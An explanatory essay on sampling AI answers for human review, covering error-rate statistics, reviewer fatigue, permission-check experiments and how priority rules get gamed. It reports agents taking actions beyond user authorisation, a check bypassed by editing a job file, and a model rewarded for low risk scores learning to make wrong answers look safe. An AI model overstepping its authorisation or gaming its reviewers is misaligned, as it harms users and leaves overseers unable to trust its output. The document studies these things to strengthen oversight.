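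If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random checks find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 checks with no errors, the service can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If one of the 300 answers is wrong, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

Random checks are too slow to rule out rare faults. By the same rule, the service would need 30,000 clean checks to show that a fault occurs in fewer than one answer in 10,000. At 20 checks a day, that would take about four years.

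These calculations assume that the reviewer's verdict is always correct. If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, they would report an error rate of about 1.8% instead of 2.2%, and 300 clean checks would only show that the rate is below 1.25%. If the service has measured the catch rate with planted faults, it can correct the estimate by dividing the reported error rate by the catch rate.

### Weighting answers by their chance of review

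Answers can have different chances of review and still give an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average. The service has to know each answer's chance and weight each reviewed answer by one divided by that chance:

estimated number of wrong answers = sum over reviewed wrong answers of 1/π

where π is the answer's chance of review. Horvitz and Thompson published this method in 1952. It works because an answer with a one in 45 chance of review enters the sum one time in 45 and counts 45 times when it does, so on average it counts once.

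In the running example, the top 100 answers are certain to be reviewed, so each wrong one counts once. Each of the other 900 has a 20 in 900 chance of review, or one in 45, so each wrong one that reviewers find counts 45 times. On average, reviewers find 30 wrong answers a day in the first group and 0.44 in the second, so the average estimate is 30 + 0.44 × 45 ≈ 50, which is the true number of wrong answers.

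A single day's estimate is far less reliable. On about two days in three, the random checks find no errors and the estimated error rate is 3%. One wrong answer among those checked raises the estimate to 7.5%. The method also fails if some answers have no chance of review, because no weight can make up for answers that never enter the sum.

### Using an AI rater as the baseline

An AI rater can grade all 1,000 answers cheaply, and the service can use human verdicts to correct the rater's average. Let f be the AI's rating and y the human verdict, with 1 for wrong and 0 for right. Let r be 1 if a person reviewed the answer and 0 if nobody did. Then

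estimated error rate = average over all answers of [f + (y − f) × r/π]

Every answer contributes its AI rating, f. A reviewed answer also contributes the difference between the human verdict, y, and the AI rating. This difference is divided by π, the answer's probability of being reviewed, to account for similar answers that nobody reviewed. If r is 1 for reviewed answers and 0 for the rest, r/π is 1 on average. Each answer therefore contributes f + (y − f) = y on average, so the AI's mistakes cancel out however inaccurate it is.

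When every answer has the same chance of review, this method is called prediction-powered inference. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) extended it to active inference, in which people are more likely to check the answers that the AI has probably misjudged.

A bad rater leaves the estimate unbiased but can make it noisier. Suppose 13 of the 600 randomly checked answers are wrong. A good rater catches 10 of them and wrongly flags 2 right answers, so it disagrees with people 5 times. The standard error falls from 0.6 to 0.37 points. Without the rater, that precision would take about 2.5 times as many human checks. A weaker rater catches 8 and wrongly flags 10 right answers, so it disagrees 15 times. The standard error rises to 0.65 points, so the service would get a more precise estimate by ignoring this rater.

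A better option is to give the weaker rater less influence. Ye and colleagues multiply the AI's ratings by a factor between 0 and 1, which they estimate from the answers that people and the AI have both rated. With the best factor for the weaker rater, about 0.44, the standard error would be 0.51 points, so even a poor rater can help a little.

### Which answers people should check

Let e² be the expected squared difference between the human and AI verdicts on an answer, and N the number of answers. The variance that comes from checking only some of the answers is

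(1/N²) × sum over answers of e² × (1/π − 1)

The service wants to make this as small as possible with a fixed number of checks, so the chances π must add up to that number. Slightly raising one answer's chance reduces the sum by e²/π² per unit of added chance. If this reduction is larger for one answer than for another, moving some chance from the second to the first lowers the variance. The variance is lowest when e²/π² is equal for all answers, which means that π is proportional to e. People should therefore check each answer with a chance proportional to the expected size of the AI's error.

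With yes-or-no verdicts, e² is the probability that the AI is wrong, so e is the square root of that probability. Suppose the AI misjudges 9% of 100 long answers and 1% of 800 short ones. A long answer is nine times as likely to be misjudged but should be only three times as likely to be checked. With 22 checks, this means about 6 long answers and 16 short ones, and the variance is 21% lower than with uniform sampling. If each long answer were instead nine times as likely to be checked, the variance would be the same as with uniform sampling, because the sample would include fewer short answers, each with a larger weight.

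Overconfident raters can make active inference unreliable. If the AI is almost certain about an answer, its chance of a check might be one in 1,000. If someone does check it and the AI was wrong, that one mistake counts 1,000 times. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the two methods:

chance of a check = (1 − τ) × active chance + τ × uniform chance

The default value of τ is 0.5 when the model learns during data collection. Each answer then has at least half the chance of being picked that it would have under uniform sampling, so its weight is at most twice as large.

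A fixed mix of uniform and active sampling may be too cautious for a good rater and not cautious enough for a bad one. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mix from the data instead. They use some initial human labels to estimate how large the AI's errors are, then choose the mix that minimises the worst-case variance, allowing for mistakes in those estimates. With few early labels, the method stays close to uniform sampling, and it shifts towards active sampling as the estimates improve.

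In one test, GPT-4o labelled texts for political bias, politeness and misinformation and gave its confidence in each label. Sampling by stated confidence alone often produced wide confidence intervals. The robust mix was essentially never worse than uniform or active sampling, and was sometimes much better than both. The method depends on a setting for how large the mistakes in the error estimates might be, and a poor choice can push the mix too far toward uniform or active sampling.

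### How many human labels these methods save

Much of the saving in human review can come from using the AI's predictions as a baseline rather than from choosing which items to check. Zrnic and Candès used a survey about Joe Biden's political messaging after the 2020 US election, with a model predicting each person's opinion from details such as age and party. Active inference, which uses these predictions and also chooses whose answers to collect, needed over 85% fewer human answers than an ordinary random sample, but only about 25% fewer than random sampling that used the same predictions as a baseline.

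Selection mattered more for estimating the relationship between age and income in census data, where active inference needed over 60% fewer labels than random sampling and the same baseline. But when the survey model was trained on only 10 examples, active selection could do worse than random selection unless the model kept learning from new answers.

A service can also choose how much to spend on AI ratings and how much on human ones. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share of items for the more expensive rater to check when selection is random:

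share = √[(AI cost / human cost) × AI error / (human variance − AI error)]

AI error is the average squared difference between the AI and human ratings, and human variance is how much the human ratings vary. For the good rater above, these are 0.0083 and 0.0212. If an AI rating costs a hundredth as much as a human one, people should check about 8% of the answers, which makes the total cost of reaching a given accuracy about half that of using people alone. For the weaker rater, the AI error of 0.025 is larger than the human variance, so people should rate every answer in the sample unless the service reduces the rater's influence.

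The active version again makes the chance of a check proportional to the expected size of the AI's error, but it sends every item above a certain level of uncertainty to the expensive rater. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in Chatbot Arena, a dataset of comparisons between chatbots. To reach a typical error of 5 percentage points, it needed about 40% of the budget required when using the expensive rater alone.

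That result does not measure savings in human work, because the expensive rater was a majority vote of ten judgments by Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers could also estimate the method's settings from comparisons between other models, and the gains were smaller when they had to use the first 200 labels for this instead.

Another test used human labels of whether answers were correct and supported by a source. Both the random and active versions did better than human labels alone. The active version did little better than the random one because the AI's estimated uncertainty varied little between answers. A version based on the AI's true errors would often have done much better. Random checks with an AI baseline are therefore a reasonable starting point until a service has shown that its AI rater's uncertainty helps predict the rater's errors.

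The rule that Ye and colleagues use to divide human labels between tasks has a simple formula. Let A be the variance in human answers that remains after the best use of the AI's predictions. If a task has importance w and each of its labels costs c, then

number of labels for a task ∝ √(w × A / c)

A task with four times the remaining variance should get twice as many labels. Because this variance is unknown at first, the method estimates it as labels arrive. It gives each new label to the task with the largest expected reduction in error per unit of cost, with a bonus for tasks with few labels.

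In a simulation of 100 tasks, this way of allocating labels matched the accuracy of equal allocation with up to 22.7% fewer labels. The saving was at most 4.5% on a real survey of 68 questions, in which GPT-4.1-mini predicted the answers of more than 2,000 people. In both comparisons, the two methods used the AI's predictions in the same way, so the saving came only from allocating labels differently.

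Equal allocation did better on the real survey with fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, mainly because of the yes-or-no questions. If the first few people happened to give the same answer to one of these, the question looked easy and received few further labels, even when the early answers were unrepresentative. A service could make the same mistake by cutting checks on a type of answer after a few checks in a row find no errors.

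### Random and targeted tax audits

Tax authorities have combined targeted and random checks for much longer than AI services have. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) aims most audits at returns that are likely to understate tax. Its National Research Program audits a random sample, with different sampling rates for different groups of taxpayers. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) puts the sample at about 15,000 returns a year. The IRS uses these random audits to estimate unpaid tax, find new kinds of misreporting, and train a score that helps target its other audits.

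The estimates take years to produce. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, notes that the IRS published its estimate for 2014–2016 in October 2022. The IRS's projections for 2020 and 2021 generally assume that taxpayers complied at the same rates as in 2014–2016. If an AI service relied on checks this old, its error rates could describe a model it no longer uses.

Even careful audits can miss unpaid tax, so the IRS adjusts its results for what examiners probably failed to detect. This raises its estimate of tax lost to individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. GAO found that the IRS had not analysed the causes of this undetected noncompliance. When reviewers miss this much, the accuracy of an estimated error rate can depend more on the adjustment for missed errors than on the sample size.

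Random audits also take examiners' time and burden people who have done nothing wrong. Henderson and colleagues, who included IRS researchers, tested whether one set of audits could both recover money and estimate misreporting. They used data from research audits from 2006 to 2014. In each simulated year, a method selected 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later.

Adaptive bin sampling predicts the underpaid tax on each return and groups returns with similar predictions into bins. It then picks a bin at random, giving bins with larger predictions a higher chance, and picks a return at random from that bin. Because each return's chance of selection is known, researchers can weight the results to estimate the average underpaid tax across all returns. One setting controls how strongly the method favours large predictions.

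| How the method chose audits | Underpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate (bias) | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, favouring revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
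| Adaptive bin sampling, favouring accuracy | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The second and third methods used a model to estimate average misreporting. Making 10% of the audits random cut the bias by more than half and reduced the tax found by about 5%, a difference within the study's margin of uncertainty. Adaptive bin sampling nearly eliminated the bias and found about as much tax, but its estimates varied much more.

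The best method depends on how the agency will use the estimate. When bias and spread are combined, the method with 10% random audits would typically miss the true figure by about 10% in a given year, compared with 25% to 31% for adaptive bin sampling. Averaging over many years reduces the spread but leaves the bias. Henderson and colleagues favour adaptive bin sampling because public agencies often need an estimate that is guaranteed to be unbiased. A service that needs a quick warning might reasonably prefer the steadier estimate from the method with 10% random audits.

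All the returns in the study came from research audits, so the results might differ for the full population of taxpayers. Henderson and colleagues warn that choosing only the returns with the highest predictions may explore too little in a larger population.

The IRS has since begun piloting AI to choose the research sample. GAO found in 2024 that the agency had not finished documenting the models, including their technical specifications. The division that produces the estimates later lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The incomplete documentation and loss of staff could undermine the estimates, because the weights are correct only if the agency knows each return's chance of selection.

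### How large the random reserve should be

If the service can't add reviews, it has to replace 20 of its 100 targeted reviews with random ones, and reviewers will correct fewer errors. The ranking limits this loss. If it works at all, the 20 lowest-ranked of the top 100 answers should contain at most a fifth of the 30 errors, or 6. At an 80% catch rate, reviewers would have corrected at most 4.8 of them. The 20 random reviews would correct about 0.5 errors, so the net loss is at most 4.3 corrections a day, and exposure rises from 52% to at most 61%. If those 20 lowest-ranked answers contained only 3 errors, the net loss would be about 2 corrections a day.

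| Random reviews a day | Standard error after 30 days, at a 2.2% error rate | Days of clean checks needed to show a rate below 1% | Corrections lost a day, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 points | 60 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.85 points | 30 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.6 points | 15 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 0.38 points | 6 | 10.5 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many random checks and loses at least four times as many corrections. The first few checks therefore improve the estimate most for each correction lost, and the right number depends on what the service would do with the result. Suppose it would start holding back more answers if over 4% of the unread ones were wrong. An estimate of 2.2% with a standard error of 0.6 points is three standard errors below that limit, so more random checks would rarely change the decision.

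The service may need more checks to notice a change quickly. If an update doubled the error rate among unread answers to 4.4%, a week of 20 checks a day would find about 6 wrong answers instead of 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thirty days of checks would find about 27 instead of 13, which would be much harder to attribute to chance. By then, about 1,200 wrong answers would have gone out unread.

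A service should adjust the share of human review it reserves for random checks over time, rather than use a fixed percentage. It can reserve a large share when it launches or changes a model, since it then knows little about its error rate or the quality of its risk scores, and reduce that share as results accumulate. It should keep some random checks permanently, because they also make the priority rule harder to game and provide training labels that don't depend on the current ranking.

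## How reviewers' own attention limits the budget

People catch a smaller share of faults when they have more to read, when they have been reading for a long time, and when they rarely find anything wrong. A budget counted in items leaves these effects out, as do the calculations so far, which treat the catch rate as fixed. Under that assumption, a service that paid for 200 reviews a day instead of 100 would catch twice as many faults among equally risky answers.

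### Time, rarity and trust in the machine

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how time spent on a task affects attention. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about one in six double jumps in the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

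People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Reading AI answers is a different task, so the exact figures may not carry over. If the pattern does, ranking should also keep reviewers more alert, because it raises the share of wrong answers in the queue from 5% to 30%. The Swedish mammography trial similarly concentrated second readings on high-risk examinations.

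The random reserve has the opposite problem, because only 2.2% of the unread answers are wrong. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of faults in the ranked queue but only 60% in the random reserve. They would report an error rate of 1.3% among the unread answers. Correcting this with the 80% catch rate would raise the estimate to 1.7%, still below the true 2.2%.

Reviewers may also read less carefully because an AI has already given an answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. But a reviewer can be careless without trusting the AI very much. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, even though they gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment.

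An older experiment suggests that better AI makes reviewers less attentive, though the account is second-hand. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's description of a study in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters judge 44 job applications. According to Mollick, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

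### An experiment with 1,053 people

The largest test of attention to AI agents' requests is Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, mentioned earlier. A research vendor recruited the 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were joining a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and approved or refused Claude Code's permission requests. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

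The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, an automatic check that replaces the permission requests, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how many commands only one of the two stopped, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
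| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the people and the check would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 6 more than the check alone. If people's misses had been unrelated to the check's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the check allowed, rather than 6. Those commands were apparently harder for people too.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The check's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people and don't show how any one person changed with fatigue. Testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests, which would explain part of the fall.

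Anthropic was testing its own product, and the task was artificial. Approving a command in a disposable test environment does little harm, so the testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own code. The testers' background is also a little unclear, since they are described as professional testers in the article and as developers in Anthropic's chart. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. Both should have made the faults easier to catch than in ordinary work.

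The study also didn't report how often the check would have blocked safe commands. The 89% means little without that rate, because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the rate for an earlier version of the check, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real commands and other tool calls by the company's staff.

Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production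 systems themselves.

### When the automatic check did badly

An independent test of the check in April 2026 produced very different results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for maintenance work such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting stale files. Many requests were vague about which items the user meant. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected items the user had not authorised. The check let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81%.

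This was partly because the check did not examine edits to files inside the project folder. If it blocked a command to cancel someone else's job, the agent could still delete that job from a file that listed jobs. But even among the actions it did examine, the check missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

| | Anthropic's study | AmPermBench |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the check | August 2026 | April 2026 |
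| Unsafe actions | 1,053, one per tester | 142, from 128 requests |
| What made them unsafe | The command was clearly dangerous | The action went beyond what the user had asked for |
| Share the check blocked | 89% | 19% overall, 30% of those it examined |
| Safe actions blocked | Not reported | 20% overall, 32% of those it examined |
| Compared with people | Yes | No |

The kind of danger probably explains much of the difference between the two tests, although Anthropic also strengthened the check between them. A command to cancel one job looks ordinary whether or not the job belongs to the user. The check received only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so that the agent's arguments could not influence it, but this also meant it could not look up who owned the job. Anthropic had found a similar weakness in its own tests, where the April version missed 17% of 52 real actions that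 went too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised items close together, so the miss rate they measured does not reflect normal use. They also did not test whether people would do better. But users know which jobs they meant, and the conversation may not include that information. Asking them to clarify an ambiguous request is therefore probably a better use of their attention than asking them to spot an obviously destructive command.

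### Plans and single actions

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single permission requests, which might suggest that they pay attention to plans and not to requests. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

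But the gap could exist even if people read both equally carefully. A plan covers many actions, and a user may reject it because of any one of them. If users objected to 3% of actions, independently of each other, they would object to something in 39% of plans with 16 actions each, since 1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39. They may also reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different design, whereas they would have few such preferences about a request to run a command.

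A single request may also not contain enough information to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites a user's complaint that permission prompts in Claude's desktop app have no option to explain a command, which encourages people to approve it anyway. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of information directly. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, but several steps earlier the agent had filled the file with raw invoice data.

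Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The researchers assigned them to four groups, which saw different amounts of information:

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
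| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Reviewers with more information clearly made fewer unsafe approvals. The further benefit of organising the facts is less certain, because the adjusted difference between the last two rows plausibly ranges from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

The better displays also take about twice as long to judge as the short description. If the median times held for an hour, a reviewer could judge about 220 short descriptions and catch 50 unsafe requests, or about 108 organised displays and catch 41. Reviewers therefore catch more unsafe requests per hour with the short description, provided there is an endless supply of equally risky requests. But when an agent needs an answer to every request, reviewers using the short description let through more than twice as many unsafe actions.

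Reducing the number of requests alone is not enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which exceeded the user's instructions. One group reviewed each action individually. Another first set rules for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

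The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group with rules let through about 60% of the overreaching actions, compared with about 40% in the group that approved each action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of these actions still reached them as requests, which they approved. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, 133 had human approval. Eighteen requests are probably too few to exhaust anyone, so the failure looks more like poor judgment of individual requests than fatigue. A plan or batch has to make decisions easier as well as less frequent.

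### How many reviews are too many

A simple model shows why more reviews can catch fewer faults. Suppose a person who does k reviews in a day has a catch rate of 0.9 − 0.002k, because a longer queue makes them read every item faster. If every answer has the same risk r of being wrong, then

expected catches = r × k × (0.9 − 0.002k)

The slope of this curve is r × (0.9 − 0.004k), which is zero at k = 225. Beyond that, what the person gains by opening another answer is less than what they lose by reading all the others faster. These are the results at 5% risk:

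| Reviews a day | Catch rate | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 70% | 3.5 |
| 225 | 45% | 5.1 |
| 300 | 30% | 4.5 |
| 400 | 10% | 2.0 |

A person who does 400 reviews catches no more faults than one who does 50. The workload with the most catches is not necessarily the best either, because its last 125 reviews add only 1.6 catches.

With a good ranking, the number of wrong answers caught peaks at a smaller review load. If one person read the service's top 100 answers, they would catch 21 of the 30 wrong ones. If they read the top 200, they would catch only 16 of about 32, because the second hundred contains few wrong answers and reading it takes attention away from the first.

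The result depends on how a heavy load affects attention. If reviewers tire gradually instead of rushing from the start, the formula might give the catch rate for the kth review alone. Later reviews would then not affect earlier ones, and total catches would keep rising until the 450th review. A service could reduce the effect of this fatigue by putting the riskiest answers first. It can't do this with agents' permission requests, which arrive as the work proceeds, so a dangerous request may come after hundreds of harmless ones.

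Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this case. The reviewer catches everything for the first C requests, and then the catch rate falls by 2 percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. With C at 25, the 50th request has a 50% catch rate. An automatic guard scores 125 agent actions for risk and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. These are the shares of dangerous actions that get through:

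| Requests before fatigue begins | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | If the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, asking a person about every action is less safe than asking about roughly two-thirds of them. Turan stresses that this result follows directly from the fatigue curve, which is assumed rather than fitted to data from people. Anthropic's experiment supports the assumption that attention declines, but not the assumed starting level, because its testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early on. People who start that low have much less attention to lose, so reducing requests might help less than the model predicts.

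The same limit applies to larger systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines failures that include oversight becoming overloaded faster than people can intervene. An attacker could also overload reviewers on purpose, which the next section covers.

### Paying for vigilance

Reviewers also choose how carefully to check, and they have less reason to be careful as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. When the AI is almost always right, a reviewer who approves everything gets almost the same results as a careful one. An organisation that pays for results must therefore pay reviewers more as the AI improves to make careful review worth their effort.

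Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version. Let p be the probability that the AI is wrong and q the probability that the reviewer corrects it. The final answer is right with probability

1 − p × (1 − q)

Suppose a share p of answers are wrong, and a reviewer earns R for each correct verdict. Catching a share q of the wrong answers takes effort that the reviewer values at q²/2. Raising q increases their expected pay by only pR per unit, so they will choose q = pR. To get an 80% catch rate, the service has to pay 0.8/p per correct verdict. That is 16 when 5% of answers are wrong and 160 when 0.5% are, although the reviewer values the effort at only 0.32 in both cases.

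More elaborate pay schemes do not solve the problem if they are based only on whether the final answers are right. Yin and colleagues show that the cost still grows without limit as errors become rarer, though perhaps more slowly. Random spot checks of ordinary work have the same weakness, because a careless reviewer would pass nearly all of them.

Their solution is to plant wrong answers in the queue and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. If a share s of the items are planted and the bonus is b, the reviewer in the example chooses a catch rate of q = s × b, regardless of the AI's error rate. With 5% of items planted and a bonus of 16, the catch rate is 80% and the average bonus is 0.05 × 0.8 × 16 = 0.64 per review. Paying for accuracy would cost about 16 per review at a 5% error rate.

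This assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, know how often the AI errs, and can't tell planted faults from real ones. Many reviewers would make some effort out of professional pride, but Wharton argues that professional norms are not enough when the AI rarely fails. It also warns in its summary that organisations might rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

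An AI with predictable weak areas is a better option because people know where to look. A good ranking has much the same effect. In the service's top 100 answers, 30% of which are wrong, the payment needed for an 80% catch rate falls from 16 to about 2.7.

### Keeping reviewers alert

Planted faults also measure the catch rate, which the service needs for nearly every other calculation. If the service plants faults in 5 of its 100 daily reviews, it will have 150 results after 30 days, enough to estimate an 80% catch rate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the planted faults replace the lowest-ranked answers in the queue, the service loses at most 1.2 real corrections a day. It should plant some among the random checks too, since reviewers may be less alert there.

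Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make planted faults. Altering a correct AI answer is easy to do in large numbers, but the result may not resemble a natural mistake. Reusing real errors that people have already corrected avoids that problem, but the supply is limited. If reviewers learn to recognise the planted faults, they can collect the bonus and still miss the real ones, and the measured catch rate will be too high. The service also has to remove any planted faults that reviewers miss, so that they don't reach users.

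Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose treating a reviewer's failure to catch a planted fault as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. They also suggest watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same. They acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers could misuse it to judge performance, and that reviewers may start working to score well on the measures.

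Breaks and rotation do not depend on reviewers noticing that they are tired. In the load model above, one person who reads 200 answers at 5% risk catches 5 of the 10 wrong ones, while two people who read 100 each catch 7 between them. The number of reviews is the same, but using two people costs more if the service pays by the day.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend fewer, larger decisions. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, so that the reviewer can judge related actions in context. This suits reversible work, since the agent has already made the changes by the time they are reviewed. For irreversible steps, people need to approve a plan beforehand. But experienced developers sometimes assume the agent will follow the plan, so software should check that it does and ask for approval again if it doesn't.

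Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that overseeing AI wears down the skills that oversight requires. They draw on a 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", in which Bainbridge observed that operators lose practice as machines take over more of the work and are then least prepared when something goes wrong. Rest would not fix this, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train a model on approvals from tired reviewers, the model may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make careless approval even more likely.

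Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns documents for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that they have to authorise as the work unfolds. They also think that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. They agree that better tools, such as clearer explanations and logs, are necessary, and Hossain and colleagues' results support this. But these tools won't be enough, because no display can stop someone from tiring over a long shift or give them expertise they lack.

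Lasting harm to reviewers' skills is less well established than short-term lapses. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on self-reports and on studies of other kinds of automation, and they did not test the remedies they propose. A service can test some of these, such as breaks or rotation, by introducing them for a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and comparing how many planted faults each half catches.

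## How a priority rule can be gamed, and what protects it

When a service adopts a priority rule, errors can move to the answers that nobody reads. The calculations so far assume that this doesn't happen. Users can word their requests to get a low priority score, and training can unintentionally shift a model's mistakes into answers that reviewers don't see. Outsiders can plant data that misdirects human labelling, and managers can improve the review statistics without improving the answers.

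### People who aim for a low score

Strategic classification is the study of people who change what a classifier sees in order to get a better result. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) describes the standard model, which it credits to Hardt and colleagues (2016). The decision-maker commits to a classifier f, and each person then changes their features from x to x′ if the better result is worth the effort:

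choose x′ to maximise f(x′) − λ × c(x, x′)

Here f is 1 for a favourable result and 0 otherwise, c is the cost of the change, and λ is how much that cost matters to the person.

In a review queue, the favourable result is often to avoid review. Suppose a tool sends a person every code change with a risk score above 0.30. Avoiding the wait is worth 1 to an engineer, and each 0.10 cut in the score, for example by splitting a change into smaller ones, takes effort worth 0.5. Engineers will therefore lower a score by up to 0.20, and every change that started between 0.30 and 0.50 will escape review. Lowering the cutoff to 0.10 would again catch everything that started above 0.30. But engineers whose changes started between 0.10 and 0.30 would then have to split them too, to avoid a review they didn't need.

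Splitting a change into smaller ones might also make it safer. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) counts altering a feature as real improvement if the feature causes a good outcome, and as gaming if it merely accompanies one. People near a cutoff are the most tempted to game. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), they prefer an easy manipulation that might fail over a difficult improvement that would certainly work.

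### Errors that training moves out of sight

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists four variants, which Manheim and Garrabrant named, and each can affect a risk score:

- **Regressional:** some of the lowest scores are low only by luck, so choosing answers by low score also selects the score's mistakes.
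- **Extremal:** the score works on ordinary answers but fails on the unusual ones that heavy optimisation produces.
- **Causal:** adding something that tends to accompany correct answers, such as citations, lowers the score without making the answer correct.
- **Adversarial:** someone exploits the score's weaknesses on purpose.

Only the adversarial variant requires intent.

Suppose the service trains its model on its reviewers' corrections, which all come from the 100 answers ranked as riskiest. If each round of training halves the errors in those answers but doesn't reduce errors in the rest, two rounds cut the errors in the top 100 from 30 to 7.5, while 20 remain in the unread answers. Total errors fall from 50 to 27.5, but the share in unread answers rises from 40% to 73%.

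The result is worse if the service rewards the model directly for low risk scores. The model can then earn a higher reward by making wrong answers look safe, so all 50 errors could remain but score below the cutoff. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as learning to look good under evaluation without meeting the real objective.

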